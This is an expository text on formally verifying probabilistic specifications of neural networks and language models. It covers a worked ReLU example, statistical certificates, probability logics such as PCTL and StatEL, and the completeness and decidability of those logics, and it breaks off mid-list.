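# Formal verification of probabilistic specifications for learned systems with unbounded inputs

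## What a probabilistic specification of a learned system says

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement, called its specification. A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training, such as a neural network or a larger program that contains one. Most work on verifying neural networks concerns worst-case specifications, which require a property to hold for every input in a set. A probabilistic specification requires the property to hold with at least a stated probability when inputs come from a stated distribution. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes both forms among its research aims.

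Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, gave two reasons for preferring the probabilistic form. The processes that networks model are random, so a network that goes wrong only on very unlikely inputs may reasonably count as robust. Training is also random, so a network is unlikely to behave flawlessly over its whole input space. They acknowledge a weakness in their argument, which is that the input distribution is usually unknown and has to be approximated from data. The worst-case form is still needed against deliberate attack, because an adversary who picks the inputs does not sample them from that distribution.

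### The general form

The system is a function f that turns an input x into an output f(x). The input distribution D assigns probabilities to inputs. The event φ(x, f(x)) is the condition that counts as acceptable behaviour, and it may refer to the input as well as the output, since a steering command that is right on one road is wrong on another. For x drawn from D, the specification is

P(φ(x, f(x))) ≥ 1 − ε,

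where ε is the failure probability that the author of the claim will tolerate. "The network is 99.9% safe" is neither true nor false until somebody names D and φ.

Setting ε = 0 does not quite give a worst-case specification. Under a continuous distribution, each point has probability zero, so a network can fail at isolated inputs and still satisfy the claim with probability 1.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, write φ as an inequality, g(x, f(x)) ≥ 0, and allow one specification to combine several such probabilities. Their example is demographic parity, a fairness requirement that could apply to a hiring network. The probability of a "yes" for a disadvantaged applicant, divided by the probability for an advantaged one, must be at least some γ, commonly 0.8. Each of these conditional probabilities is a ratio, so a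 verifier has to bound four probabilities and combine the bounds.

### A network with an exact answer

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). It leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a network layer as multiplication by a weight matrix, addition of a bias vector, and then an activation function such as ReLU. Two ReLU units are enough for a running example:

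f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 2), with x standard normal, safe when f(x) ≥ −1.

The standard normal distribution is the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its values have no limit in either direction.

For x ≤ 0, both units output zero, so f(x) = 0. Between 0 and 2, only ReLU(x) is active, so f(x) = x. Above 2, f(x) = x − 2(x − 2) = 4 − x, which decreases without bound. Every input up to x = 2 is therefore safe. Beyond that, the condition 4 − x ≥ −1 holds only up to x = 5, so the network fails exactly when x > 5.

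The worst-case claim holds on [−5, 5] but not for all real x, since f(6) = −2, for instance. The failure probability is P(x > 5) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or about one input in 3.5 million, so the probabilistic specification holds at ε = 10⁻⁶ but not at ε = 10⁻⁷.

The failure probability depends on the distribution as much as on the network. If the true standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1, the probability rises almost tenfold, to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, and the claim at ε = 10⁻⁶ becomes false. Under a standard Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, the network fails on about 6% of inputs. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) addresses uncertainty about the distribution by requiring the property to hold under every distribution in a set. The worst-case specification is the special case in which each distribution in the set puts all its probability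 on a single input.

### Where the chance comes from

In the running network all the chance is in the input. It can also be in the weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights in place of one fixed value for each, and a network with Monte Carlo dropout switches off units at random while it runs. For Bayesian networks, *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) and *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) both study the quantity

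P over w (for all x in X, f_w(x) is in S),

where w stands for the weights, X is a set of inputs and S a set of safe outputs. No input distribution appears in it.

The meaning of a probabilistic specification depends on the order of "with probability" and "for all". Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, and each draw of the weights gives a network that fails on one randomly placed band of width 0.01. For any fixed input, the network is correct with probability about 99%, but the probability that it is correct on all inputs is zero.

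The output can also be random. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program around it picks one at random according to those probabilities, repeating until the response ends. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) fix one prompt and seek the probability that the response passes a given automatic check. This is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that pass, where each response's probability is the product of its token probabilities.

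They also let the prompt vary, which nests one probability inside another. A prompt counts as risky when its probability of a passing response falls below a threshold τ, and the outer probability is the fraction of a prompt distribution that is risky. For their distributions of adversarial contexts, they report with 95% confidence that at least 42% of prompts were risky on every task and model they tried. A single overall failure rate would be a weaker claim, because it doesn't distinguish a model that always fails on 1% of prompts from one that fails 1% of the time on every prompt.

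### Three ways for an input to be unbounded

Inputs are unbounded when there is no limit on their values, their length, or the number of steps over which they arrive.

The most familiar unbounded inputs are those whose values have no limit. Boetius and colleagues restrict inputs to a bounded box in their worst-case problem but allow the box to extend to infinity in their probabilistic problem. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, point out that engineers usually model noise as normally distributed, and that existing methods for bounding a network's output can hardly handle such inputs. Berrada and colleagues instead assume a bounded box, on the grounds that inputs to neural networks are bounded. This is true of pixels, and physical sensors also saturate, but a specification that uses a normal distribution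 is a claim about the whole distribution, including its tails.

The relevant limit is length for texts and number of nodes for graphs. Each token in a text comes from a finite vocabulary, but the text can have any number of tokens. Capping the length makes the set of possible texts finite, but it can still be very large. For example, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens.

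A learned system can receive an unlimited number of inputs, as when a controller meets a new disturbance at every step and never stops running. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) treats a case in which a network with random weights steers a system, and no run from a permitted starting state may ever reach an unsafe one. Even a small failure probability per step accumulates over such a run. If the inputs are independent and the chance of at least one failure is about 25% within a million steps, it is about 94% within ten million and 1 over an unlimited run. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same observation about language models in large-scale use, where improbable outputs can eventually become certain.

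### What a verifier can promise

A verifier is an algorithm that tries to prove or disprove a specification. Boetius and colleagues call it sound if every proof and counterexample it produces is valid, and complete if it produces one or the other for any network in finite time.

Interval arithmetic, which carries a range of values through the network one operation at a time, is sound but incomplete. For the running example network on [0, 5], the unit ReLU(x) ranges over [0, 5] and ReLU(x − 2) over [0, 3], so the method gives 0 − 2·3 = −6 as a lower bound on f. The true minimum is −1. The bound is correct but too loose to be useful here, because the method does not account for both units depending on the same x. Splitting the region into cells and bounding each one separately (branch and bound) recovers much of the lost precision.

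Completeness for probabilities needs a further condition. Boetius and colleagues prove that their verifier is complete on the assumption, among others, that the true value does not equal the threshold. If ε equals P(x > 5) in the running example, the specification holds with equality, and lower bounds that converge to 1 − ε may never reach it. Changing the threshold slightly avoids this problem, which is why Boetius and colleagues call the assumption only mildly restrictive.

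A class of questions is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the right answer, so decidability does not depend on which tool one uses. Bollig shows that worst-case properties of ReLU networks are decidable over all real inputs, without bounds, if they can be written in linear real arithmetic, a logic of comparisons between weighted sums. "For all x, f(x) ≥ −1" is such a sentence, and the algorithm returns "false". Unbounded input values therefore do not by themselves make a question undecidable, but unbounded input length can. Bollig proves that for recurrent networks, which read sequences of any length, the emptiness problem (whether the network accepts any input at all) is undecidable. The result on ReLU networks also does not automatically extend to probabilities, since P(x > 5) is an integral of an exponential function, which linear real arithmetic cannot express.

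### Three grades of answer

The strongest answer is a sound interval, which is guaranteed to contain the true probability if the assumptions hold. Li and colleagues compute the lower end by adding up the probabilities of the input regions they have proved safe, and the upper end by subtracting from 1 the probabilities of the regions they have proved unsafe. Wadhwa and colleagues do the same with responses instead of regions.

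For the running network, the worst-case proof on [−5, 5] already bounds the probability of safety. Inputs outside [−5, 5] have probability of about 5.73 × 10⁻⁷, so the probability of safety lies between 1 − 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 (rounding the lower end down keeps the bound sound). This is enough to certify ε = 10⁻⁶ but leaves ε = 10⁻⁷ undecided. Rounding matters at this scale, and Boetius and colleagues state that their method does not yet account for floating-point error.

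A statistical certificate is a bound computed from random samples that is correct with a stated confidence. Obtaining one only requires running the system. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) fed Cauchy-distributed inputs to a small ReLU network and tested whether its output stayed within 20,000 of the origin with probability 0.999. At a confidence of 0.999, one of its two methods needed 12,510 samples and the other 3,800,452. The unbounded inputs caused no difficulty, but very rare failures are hard to bound by sampling. A million samples without a failure support, at 95% confidence, an upper bound of only about 3 × 10⁻⁶ on the failure probability. This is too weak to establish the ε = 10⁻⁶ that the interval certified without sampling.

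An estimate alone does not guarantee an upper or lower bound on the true probability. The simplest estimate is the share of failures in a sample. About three in four samples of a million inputs to the running network contain no failures, which makes the estimate zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that a sample mean that is almost always zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. More sophisticated estimators can handle probabilities this small, but they can still err in both directions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* therefore scores them for both underestimates, which miss real failures, and overestimates, which raise false alarms. Such estimates are useful for deciding where to look, but they cannot prove a claim that contains "≥".

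*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, ranks verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, a sound bound on the probability of failure is level 9, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read and check. The scale has no separate level for a bound that holds with 95% confidence, although many of the certificates people can produce today are of that kind.

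### The order of work

Verification starts with a full statement of the claim, which specifies f, D, φ and ε, the random choices that the probability covers, and, for a system that keeps running, whether ε applies to one step or to the whole run. The next step is to establish whether any algorithm can decide claims of that class. If none can, a method can at best succeed on some systems and return no answer on others. It makes sense to choose a method only after both steps, based on the grade of answer the application requires.

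The result must account for any inputs the computation left out. Li and colleagues, for example, suggest replacing the input space with a bounded set that holds more than 99.999% of the probability. The remainder can be as large as 10⁻⁵, about 35 times the failure probability of the network in the running example, so the interval has to include it as undecided. The last step is to check the certificate, preferably with a different program from the one that produced it, and to compare D with the inputs the system will actually receive.

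## Writing the specification in a logic of probability

The general form P(φ(x, f(x))) ≥ 1 − ε leaves φ in ordinary language and doesn't state what P ranges over. A probability logic defines both formally. Speranski (2017) describes such a logic as a formal language, a class of structures that involve probability spaces, and a relation that determines which formulas are true in which structures. For a learned system, the formula is the specification, and the structure is the system together with its input distribution. The main languages differ in what their probabilities range over, so a claim that takes one line in one language may be impossible to write in another.

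### Linear inequalities between probabilities

Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo (1988), in *A logic for reasoning about probabilities*, introduced a language for statements such as "the probability of E1 is less than 1/3", or that one event is at least twice as probable as another. Pacuit and Sack, in *Reasoning with Probabilities*, give the grammar of the 1990 journal version. Its basic formulas have the form

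a₁P(F₁) + … + aₙP(Fₙ) ≥ r,

where the coefficients and r are rational numbers and each F is a propositional formula, built from basic propositions with "not" and "and". The same connectives combine the inequalities into longer formulas.

Such a formula can be interpreted using a truth table with a weight on every row. Three basic propositions give eight rows, whose weights add up to 1. P(F) is the total weight of the rows in which F is true. *On probability and logic* (Sernadas, Rasga and Sernadas, 2015) proves that assigning probabilities to the rows is equivalent to assigning them directly to the formulas, as long as the formulas' probabilities obey the usual rules.

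An error rate fits this language well. Let err be the proposition that the classifier's label differs from the correct one. An error rate of at most 2% is then

−1·P(err) ≥ −0.02,

which people normally abbreviate to P(err) ≤ 0.02. A comparison is just as easy. The requirement that a new model err at most half as often as the old one is P(err_old) − 2·P(err_new) ≥ 0.

The network does not appear in these formulas and affects only the weights. Query languages for networks, which can mention f directly, are a separate family. The language also has no quantifiers and cannot multiply one probability by another. It can still express a fixed threshold on a conditional probability, because P(good | cond) ≥ 0.99 is equivalent to P(good ∧ cond) − 0.99·P(cond) ≥ 0. It cannot express equality between two conditional probabilities unless the probabilities of the two conditions are known numbers.

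### Probability over a population

Halpern's *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability* studies two richer languages, both of which allow multiplication and have quantifiers over individuals and over real numbers. Speranski and Grefenshtein's *On the complexity of first-order logics of probability* (2026) restates both languages in a compact notation.

A structure for the first language has a domain of individuals, an interpretation of the predicates, and a probability distribution on the domain. The term μₓ(φ) is the probability that an individual x drawn from this distribution satisfies φ. Two variables in the subscript stand for two independent draws, which is useful for claims about pairs, such as "two similar applicants rarely get different answers".

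This is the natural language for equal acceptance rates across groups. Take job applicants as the domain, with predicates Yes for acceptance and A and B for the two groups. The specification is

μₓ(Yes(x) ∧ A(x)) · μₓ(B(x)) = μₓ(Yes(x) ∧ B(x)) · μₓ(A(x)), with μₓ(A(x)) > 0 and μₓ(B(x)) > 0.

Dividing both sides by the two group sizes gives the familiar equality of rates. On real data this is too strict. If group A has 1,000 applicants and group B has 999, the rates can be equal only when the system accepts everybody or nobody. The 0.8 rule from demographic parity gives some room. With A as the disadvantaged group, it replaces the equals sign with ≥ and multiplies the right-hand side by 0.8. (The formal language has only the constants 0 and 1, so strictly one multiplies the left side by 5 and the right side by 4, each written as a sum of ones.)

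### Probability over possible worlds

In Halpern's second language, the distribution is over a set of possible worlds instead of the domain. Each world has its own interpretation of the predicates, and μ(φ) is the total probability of the worlds in which φ is true. Halpern's example is the probability that Tweety, a particular bird, flies. In the first language this probability can only be 0 or 1, because choosing a bird at random doesn't affect whether Tweety flies.

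Halpern meant the second language for degrees of belief, but its semantics works equally well for random noise. Let the domain be the set of inputs that matter, and let each world be one draw of the noise. Correct(x) is true in a world if the classifier still labels x correctly after that world's noise has been added. Robustness to random noise is then

∀x (μ(Correct(x)) ≥ 0.99).

For every input, the noise leaves the label correct with probability at least 0.99. As with random weights, the order of the quantifier and the probability matters. The formula μ(∀x Correct(x)) ≥ 0.99 is stronger, because it requires that, with probability at least 0.99, a single draw of noise leaves every label correct. The stronger form suits a camera whose calibration error is set at random in the factory and then stays fixed, because every later image has the same error.

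Speranski and Grefenshtein allow only discrete distributions, in which countably many outcomes account for all the probability. Noise in floating-point numbers is discrete, but normally distributed noise over the real numbers requires a version of the semantics with general probability spaces.

### Probability over runs

A language model produces one token after another, so its specifications concern runs. PCTL, short for probabilistic computation tree logic, describes runs of a Markov chain, a system in which the current state fixes the probabilities of the next one. Its state formulas are true or false at a state:

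Φ ::= true | a | ¬Φ | Φ ∧ Φ | P≥p(ψ).

The sign ::= introduces a list of permitted forms. The letter a stands for a label on states, and the comparison can also be ≤, < or >. The ψ inside P is a path formula, which is true or false of a whole run:

ψ ::= X Φ | Φ₁ U Φ₂ | Φ₁ U≤k Φ₂.

X Φ means that Φ is true at the next state. Φ₁ U≤k Φ₂ means that Φ₂ becomes true within k steps and that Φ₁ is true at every state before then. Φ₁ U Φ₂ means the same, but with no limit on the number of steps. P≥p(ψ) is true at a state if the runs that start there and satisfy ψ have total probability at least p.

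For the language model, a state is the prompt plus the tokens produced so far, and the transition probabilities are those with which the program picks the next token. A finished response stays in its final state forever. The label bad marks each state in which the latest token has just completed the forbidden phrase. Avoiding the phrase for 50 tokens with probability at least 0.99 becomes

P≤0.01(true U≤50 bad),

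evaluated at the state that contains the prompt and no response yet. An equivalent form is P≥0.99(G≤50 ¬bad), where G≤50 abbreviates "at every state for 50 steps".

Several details of this specification are easy to miss. The label should depend on the decoded text, since different token sequences can spell the same phrase. A phrase that begins at token 49 and ends at token 51 does not violate the specification. The position of P matters even more. The formula

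P≥1(G≤49 P≥0.99(X ¬bad))

looks similar, but it limits the risk at each step instead of over the whole response. A model could satisfy it and still produce the phrase in almost 40% of responses, because 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.605.

PCTL is good for specifying deadlines and failures that accumulate. Konur (2010), in *Real-time and Probabilistic Temporal Logics*, describes a close relative, TPCTL, which can express that an error occurs with a given probability within 100 seconds. He reports that checking TPCTL formulas on a given system takes polynomial time. This is of limited help for a language model, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chain for 50 steps has about 10²³⁵ states.

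### Datasets as possible worlds

Kawamoto (2020), in *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, adapted statistical epistemic logic (StatEL) to classifiers. An epistemic logic is a logic of knowledge. In StatEL a possible world is a dataset, and a state in that world is one record, consisting of an input, its correct label and the classifier's prediction. Simple formulas describe single records, and three operators turn them into claims about datasets:

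- P_I F is true of a dataset if the share of records that satisfy F lies in the interval I.
- C ⊃ φ is true if φ holds for the part of the dataset that satisfies the condition C. This is how StatEL expresses conditional probability.
- K_a φ is true if φ holds for every dataset that stands in relation a to the actual one.

For a pedestrian detector, the formula pedestrian ⊃ P_[0.9, 1] detected requires a recall of at least 0.9, where recall is the share of actual pedestrians that the detector finds. Conditions can be nested. Kawamoto uses one formula for a detector's recall of 0.95 on sunny days and another for its recall of 0.8 on snowy days.

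Kawamoto also uses K to express robustness. Two datasets are related if moving each input by at most a set distance can turn the first into the second. K followed by the recall formula therefore means that recall stays at or above 0.9 however an attacker shifts the images within that distance. This claim is worst-case over the shifts and probabilistic over the images, and it involves no random noise.

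Group fairness has its own operator, which limits the total variation distance between the outputs for two groups. For yes/no decisions, this distance is the difference between the groups' acceptance rates. Limiting the difference can give different results from limiting the ratio. Acceptance rates of 2% and 1% differ by one percentage point but fail the 0.8 rule for ratios, while rates of 90% and 80% differ by ten points and pass.

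StatEL suits anyone who has a classifier and a labelled test set. Checking a formula takes time proportional to the number of records unless the formula contains K, in which case checking is usually impractical because there are too many datasets to go through. Kawamoto offers no algorithm for that case.

### Mistakes of formulation

**A missing distribution.** None of these languages requires a formula to name its distribution, which belongs to the structure, so the distribution is easy to leave out. The usual symptom is that two careful testers reach opposite verdicts on the same formula and classifier. Suppose a specification requires the pedestrian detector to have a recall of at least 0.9. If 90% of the test images with pedestrians come from sunny days and the rest from snowy ones, recall is 0.935 and the detector passes. If half come from each, recall is 0.875 and it fails. Kawamoto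 treats the test set and the true distribution as two different worlds, and only the test set is available for checking. In the language-model example, the distribution also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so the probability of the forbidden phrase is either 0 or 1.

The requirement that a car brake in at least 99% of the cases in which a pedestrian is crossing a snow-covered road is a bound on a conditional probability, P(brake | cond) ≥ 0.99. The formula P(cond → brake) ≥ 0.99 is weaker, because "cond → brake" is true whenever the condition is false. If the condition holds for only 0.5% of the inputs, a car that never brakes satisfies this formula. The formula even stays true when "brake" is replaced with something impossible, which is a way to detect the mistake.

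The linear version, P(cond ∧ brake) − 0.99·P(cond) ≥ 0, corrects this but is still trivially true if the condition has probability zero. In StatEL, C ⊃ φ and C ⊃ ¬φ are instead both false when no record satisfies C. Kawamoto suggests C ⊃ ⊥, where ⊥ is a formula that is always false, to express that no record satisfies C. Under the definition in the same paper, however, that formula can never be true. P₀ C, which says that the share of records satisfying C is zero, expresses this correctly. A condition that holds only a few times is also a problem. With five snowy pedestrian scenes in a test set, the measured rate can only move in steps of 20 percentage points, so the specification should include a minimum for P(cond) and the test report should give the number of cases.

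In the claim "We are 95% sure that at least 99% of responses are acceptable", the 99% is a probability that describes the system, while the 95% is a confidence level that describes the procedure that tested it. Statistical epistemic logic (StatEL) represents the two separately. *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2019) uses K_a φ to mean knowing φ "with a confidence specified by a", where a typically stands for a statistical test and its threshold. The claim becomes K_a P_[0.99, 1] ok, with the 95% in the subscript a.

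If the supposed success probability changes with the number of tests while the system stays the same, it has been confused with the confidence level. A run of 299 independent tests without a failure supports a success probability of at least 99% at 95% confidence, but only about 98.5% at 99% confidence. If a specification gives a single percentage, it is unclear whether its author meant the success probability or the confidence level.

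A specification may also need a knowledge operator when the distribution is uncertain. *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* (Tomović, Ognjanović and Doder, 2019) describes an agent that considers two scenarios possible, one in which an event has probability 1/2 and one in which it has probability 1/4. The agent knows that the probability is at least 1/4. Averaging the two to get 3/8 would require a further assumption about how likely each scenario is.

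**Every input, or most inputs.** Friedman, Halpern and Koller (2000), in *First-Order Conditional Logic for Default Reasoning Revisited*, warn against confusing statements about a population, such as "most birds fly", with statements about possible worlds, such as "Tweety is unlikely to fly". The equivalent confusion for a classifier is between "every input survives 99% of the noise" and "99% of inputs survive". Suppose 990 of 1,000 test images withstand any noise and the other ten fail under every draw. The average success rate is 99%, but the specification ∀x (μ(Correct(x)) ≥ 0.99) is false. Running the failed images again with fresh noise brings this out, because the same ten fail each time. If a few weak inputs are acceptable, the specification can combine Halpern's two kinds of probability:

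μₓ(μ(Correct(x)) ≥ 0.99) ≥ 0.95.

At least 95% of inputs then survive at least 99% of the noise.

Kawamoto's verbal definition of robustness begins "for any" input and any perturbed version of it, then limits the probability of a wrong label. Read literally, that probability is 0 or 1 for a deterministic classifier, because nothing is random once the perturbed input is fixed. The StatEL formula that follows takes the probability over the perturbed dataset instead. This probability is meaningful, but the formula lets an attacker succeed on a small share of the images.

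### True of one system, or valid in all

The formula P(err) ≤ 0.02 is true of some classifiers and false of others. Model checking determines whether a formula is true of a given system. A formula is valid if it is true in every structure of the logic, for every system and every distribution. For example, P(err) + P(¬err) = 1 is valid, and we can establish this without examining a network.

In StatEL, a formula can hold for one dataset or for every dataset in a model. Holding for every dataset is a stronger requirement than passing one test set, but it is weaker than validity because it still concerns a single classifier. Kawamoto considers defining the total correctness of a classifier as good recall on every possible dataset, but rejects this as impractical to test.

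A specification should not be valid, because it would then rule nothing out. Every system meets "P(safe) ≥ 0.9 or P(¬safe) ≥ 0.1", for example, even though it looks like a requirement. The negation of a specification should not be valid either, because then no system could meet the specification. Both problems are worth checking for before spending any computing time on the network.

Validity is most useful for getting from one certificate to another. The formula

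P(fail₁) ≤ 0.01 ∧ P(fail₂) ≤ 0.01 → P(fail₁ ∨ fail₂) ≤ 0.02

is valid, so two separate certificates give a combined one even if the two failures are related in some unknown way. Many steps of this kind are ordinary algebra. Halpern and Pucella (2002), in *A Logic for Reasoning about Upper Probabilities*, take any valid formula about linear inequalities and replace its variables with likelihood terms to get an axiom. From "if x ≥ 0.99 then x ≥ 0.9", the same substitution in the language of Fagin and colleagues gives "if P(safe) ≥ 0.99 then P(safe) ≥ 0.9". Kawamoto derives similar implications for classifiers. If recall stays above a threshold under every permitted shift of the images, it is also above that threshold on the original images, because leaving the images alone is one of the permitted shifts.

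Model checking can be much easier than deciding validity. Konur's survey includes TCTL, a logic for systems with clocks. Model checking is decidable for TCTL, but over dense time no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formula is true in at least one system. Validity is therefore undecidable too, since a formula is valid exactly when its negation is true in no system.

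## Which logics of probability have complete proof systems

A proof system consists of axioms and rules for deriving formulas from them. It is sound if every formula it derives is valid, and complete if it derives every valid formula. (Completeness of a verifier is a different property, concerning networks rather than formulas.) With a complete system, every valid step from one certificate to another has a proof that a machine can check. Complete systems exist for linear inequalities between probabilities, but not for most of the richer languages.

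### The axioms for linear inequalities

Fagin and colleagues gave a complete axiomatisation of their language. Its propositional part contains every tautology and the rule modus ponens, which leads from F and F → G to G. Its arithmetical part contains every valid formula about linear inequalities, with probabilities in place of the variables. Only four axioms concern probability itself:

- P(F) ≥ 0.
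- P(true) = 1.
- P(F ∧ G) + P(F ∧ ¬G) = P(F), which is known as additivity.
- P(F) = P(G) whenever F and G are logically equivalent.

Suppose a language model's responses avoid private data with probability at least 0.99 (event A) and follow a required format with probability at least 0.98 (event B). Three steps give a bound on the probability that a response does both.

1. Additivity for "true" and B, together with P(true) = 1 and the equivalence axiom, gives P(B) + P(¬B) = 1. Since P(B) ≥ 0.98, P(¬B) ≤ 0.02.
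2. Additivity for ¬B and A gives P(¬B ∧ A) + P(¬B ∧ ¬A) = P(¬B). Neither term on the left is negative, so P(¬B ∧ A) ≤ 0.02.
3. Additivity for A and B gives P(A ∧ B) + P(A ∧ ¬B) = P(A). By equivalence, P(A ∧ ¬B) is the same number as P(¬B ∧ A), so P(A ∧ B) ≥ 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97.

No sound system can derive a lower bound above 0.97 from these premises, because the probability is exactly 0.97 if the two bounds are exact and the two kinds of failure never coincide. If A and B were independent, the bound would rise to 0.9702, but the linear language cannot express independence, P(A ∧ B) = P(A)·P(B), because it has no products of probabilities.

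The completeness proof uses the truth table with a weight on every row. Additivity and equivalence are enough to prove that P(F) equals the sum of the weights of the rows in which F is true, so every formula can be rewritten as a statement about unknown row weights, which are at least 0 and add up to 1. If the formula is valid, so is the resulting statement about real numbers, and the system already includes every valid statement of this kind as an axiom.

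Fagin and colleagues proved that deciding satisfiability is NP-complete, a result Halpern and Pucella (2002) call somewhat surprising. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. Although 40 basic propositions give more than a trillion rows, a satisfiable formula with k inequalities always has a model in which at most k + 1 rows have positive weight. Given any model of the formula, fixing the left-hand side of each inequality at its present value and requiring the weights to add up to 1 gives k + 1 linear equations. If such equations have a solution without negative numbers, they also have one with at most k + 1 positive numbers and the rest zero. The weights can also be short fractions, so the whole model is short enough to write down and check. The problem is at least as hard as ordinary propositional satisfiability,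 because P(F) > 0 has a model exactly when F does.

Satisfiability remains decidable with richer arithmetic, but deciding it takes more computation. *Sharpening complexity results in quantified probability logic* shows that satisfiability can be decided in polynomial space for a language with products of probabilities, and in exponential space for one that also has quantifiers over real numbers.

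### Infinitely many premises

A system that derives every valid formula also handles any finite set of premises, because we can join them with "and" and put them in front of an arrow. Logicians call this weak completeness. Strong completeness extends it to infinite sets of premises, and here even the linear language fails. Consider the set

P(A) > 0, P(A) ≤ 1, P(A) ≤ 1/2, P(A) ≤ 1/3, P(A) ≤ 1/4, …

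No probability satisfies both P(A) > 0 and P(A) ≤ 1/n for every positive integer n, since every positive number is larger than 1/n for some n. But any finite selection of these formulas has a model. If 1/N is the smallest bound in the selection, P(A) = 1/N satisfies all of it. A finite proof uses only finitely many premises, so a system that derived a contradiction from the full set would also derive one from premises that have a model, and would therefore be unsound. Tomović and colleagues draw the same conclusion from a similar set. The cause is called failure of compactness, where a logic is compact if every set of formulas without a model has a finite subset without one.

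This matters for a verifier that keeps improving its bounds. It may prove P(fail) ≤ 1/n for n = 1, 2, 3, and so on. Together, all these bounds imply P(fail) = 0, but no finite subset of them does.

One way to restore compactness is to allow only finitely many probability values. For example, if every probability is a multiple of 1/1000, then P(A) > 0 already contradicts P(A) ≤ 1/1001. However, the logic can then no longer describe systems whose probabilities fall between the permitted values.

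Tomović and colleagues keep all the real values and change the notion of proof instead. Their Archimedean rule has infinitely many premises:

from P(F) ≥ r − 1/m for every whole number m ≥ 1/r, infer P(F) ≥ r.

In the example, P(A) ≤ 1/n is equivalent to P(¬A) ≥ 1 − 1/n. With r = 1, the rule yields P(¬A) ≥ 1, so P(A) = 0, which contradicts P(A) > 0. The paper's rule also works under conditions of the form "if G, then …". This is needed to prove the deduction theorem, by which a proof of H from F yields a proof of F → H. This rule and similar ones for knowledge give a strongly complete system for a first-order logic of knowledge and probability.

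Formulas in their system are finite, but a proof may have infinitely many lines. No machine can finish reading an infinite proof, so it cannot serve directly as a certificate. A person can instead supply a finite argument that covers all the premises at once, such as an induction on m. That argument belongs to a theory of whole numbers and needs its own proof system, which will again be incomplete.

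### When no complete system can exist

If a proof system has finite proofs that a machine can check, a program can go through all finite texts in order of length, test whether each is a proof, and print the formula it proves. If the system is also sound and complete, the program eventually prints every valid formula and no others. Validity is then semi-decidable, which means that a search halts on every valid formula but may run forever on the rest. Ordinary first-order logic is undecidable but has a complete proof system of this kind, so undecidability alone does not rule one out. Speranski points out that validity for quantified probability logics is often far from semi-decidable, which does rule one out.

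Logicians measure the distance by the quantifiers that a definition of the problem requires. The arithmetical hierarchy contains the problems that we can define with quantifiers over whole numbers. Semi-decidable problems occupy its lowest undecidable level, since "there is a proof" is one such quantifier. Three classes beyond the hierarchy are relevant here:

- Π¹₁ allows "for all sets of whole numbers" in front of an arithmetical statement.
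- Π¹∞ allows any number of quantifiers over such sets, which amounts to full second-order arithmetic.
- Π²₁ allows "for all sets of sets of whole numbers" in front of a statement of second-order arithmetic.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it is also in the class.

*Decidability and expressiveness for first-order logics of probability* (Abadi and Halpern, 1994) shows where validity for each of Halpern's two logics falls on this scale. Speranski and Grefenshtein restate the theorems for countable structures, whose individuals (and worlds, if any) can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

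| Probability over | Symbols in the language | Structures | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| a population | unary predicates only, no equality | all | decidable |
| a population | one binary predicate | all | Π²₁-complete |
| a population | one binary predicate | countable | Π¹∞-complete |
| a population | equality only | all | Π¹∞-hard |
| possible worlds | one unary predicate | all | Π²₁-complete |
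| possible worlds | one unary predicate | countable | Π¹∞-complete |
| possible worlds | equality and one constant | all | Π¹∞-hard |
| either | any | at most N individuals, N fixed | decidable |

A unary predicate applies to one individual, as in "x was accepted", and a binary predicate relates two, as in "x resembles y". A requirement that two groups of applicants have equal acceptance rates uses only unary predicates over a population, so it can be expressed in a decidable language. A requirement that two similar applicants rarely get different answers needs a binary predicate, which puts it outside that language. Robustness to random noise, ∀x (μ(Correct(x)) ≥ 0.99), uses a single unary predicate, but its probability is over possible worlds, and in that setting one unary predicate is enough to make validity Π²₁-complete.

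The decidable cases are those in which the language cannot attach a real number to each individual. When probabilities are over possible worlds, μ(U(x)) is a number that depends on x. When they are over a population, a binary predicate B also gives each x its own number, μ_z(B(z, x)), which is the share of individuals that stand in relation B to x. A unary predicate U over a population does not, because μ_x(U(x)) is one number for the whole population.

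Equality over a population attaches a number too, since μ_z(z = x) is the weight of x in the distribution. The following requirements then define the whole numbers:

- Some individual has weight 1/2.
- For every real a ≥ 1, if some individual has weight 1/(a(a+1)), then some individual has weight 1/((a+1)(a+2)).

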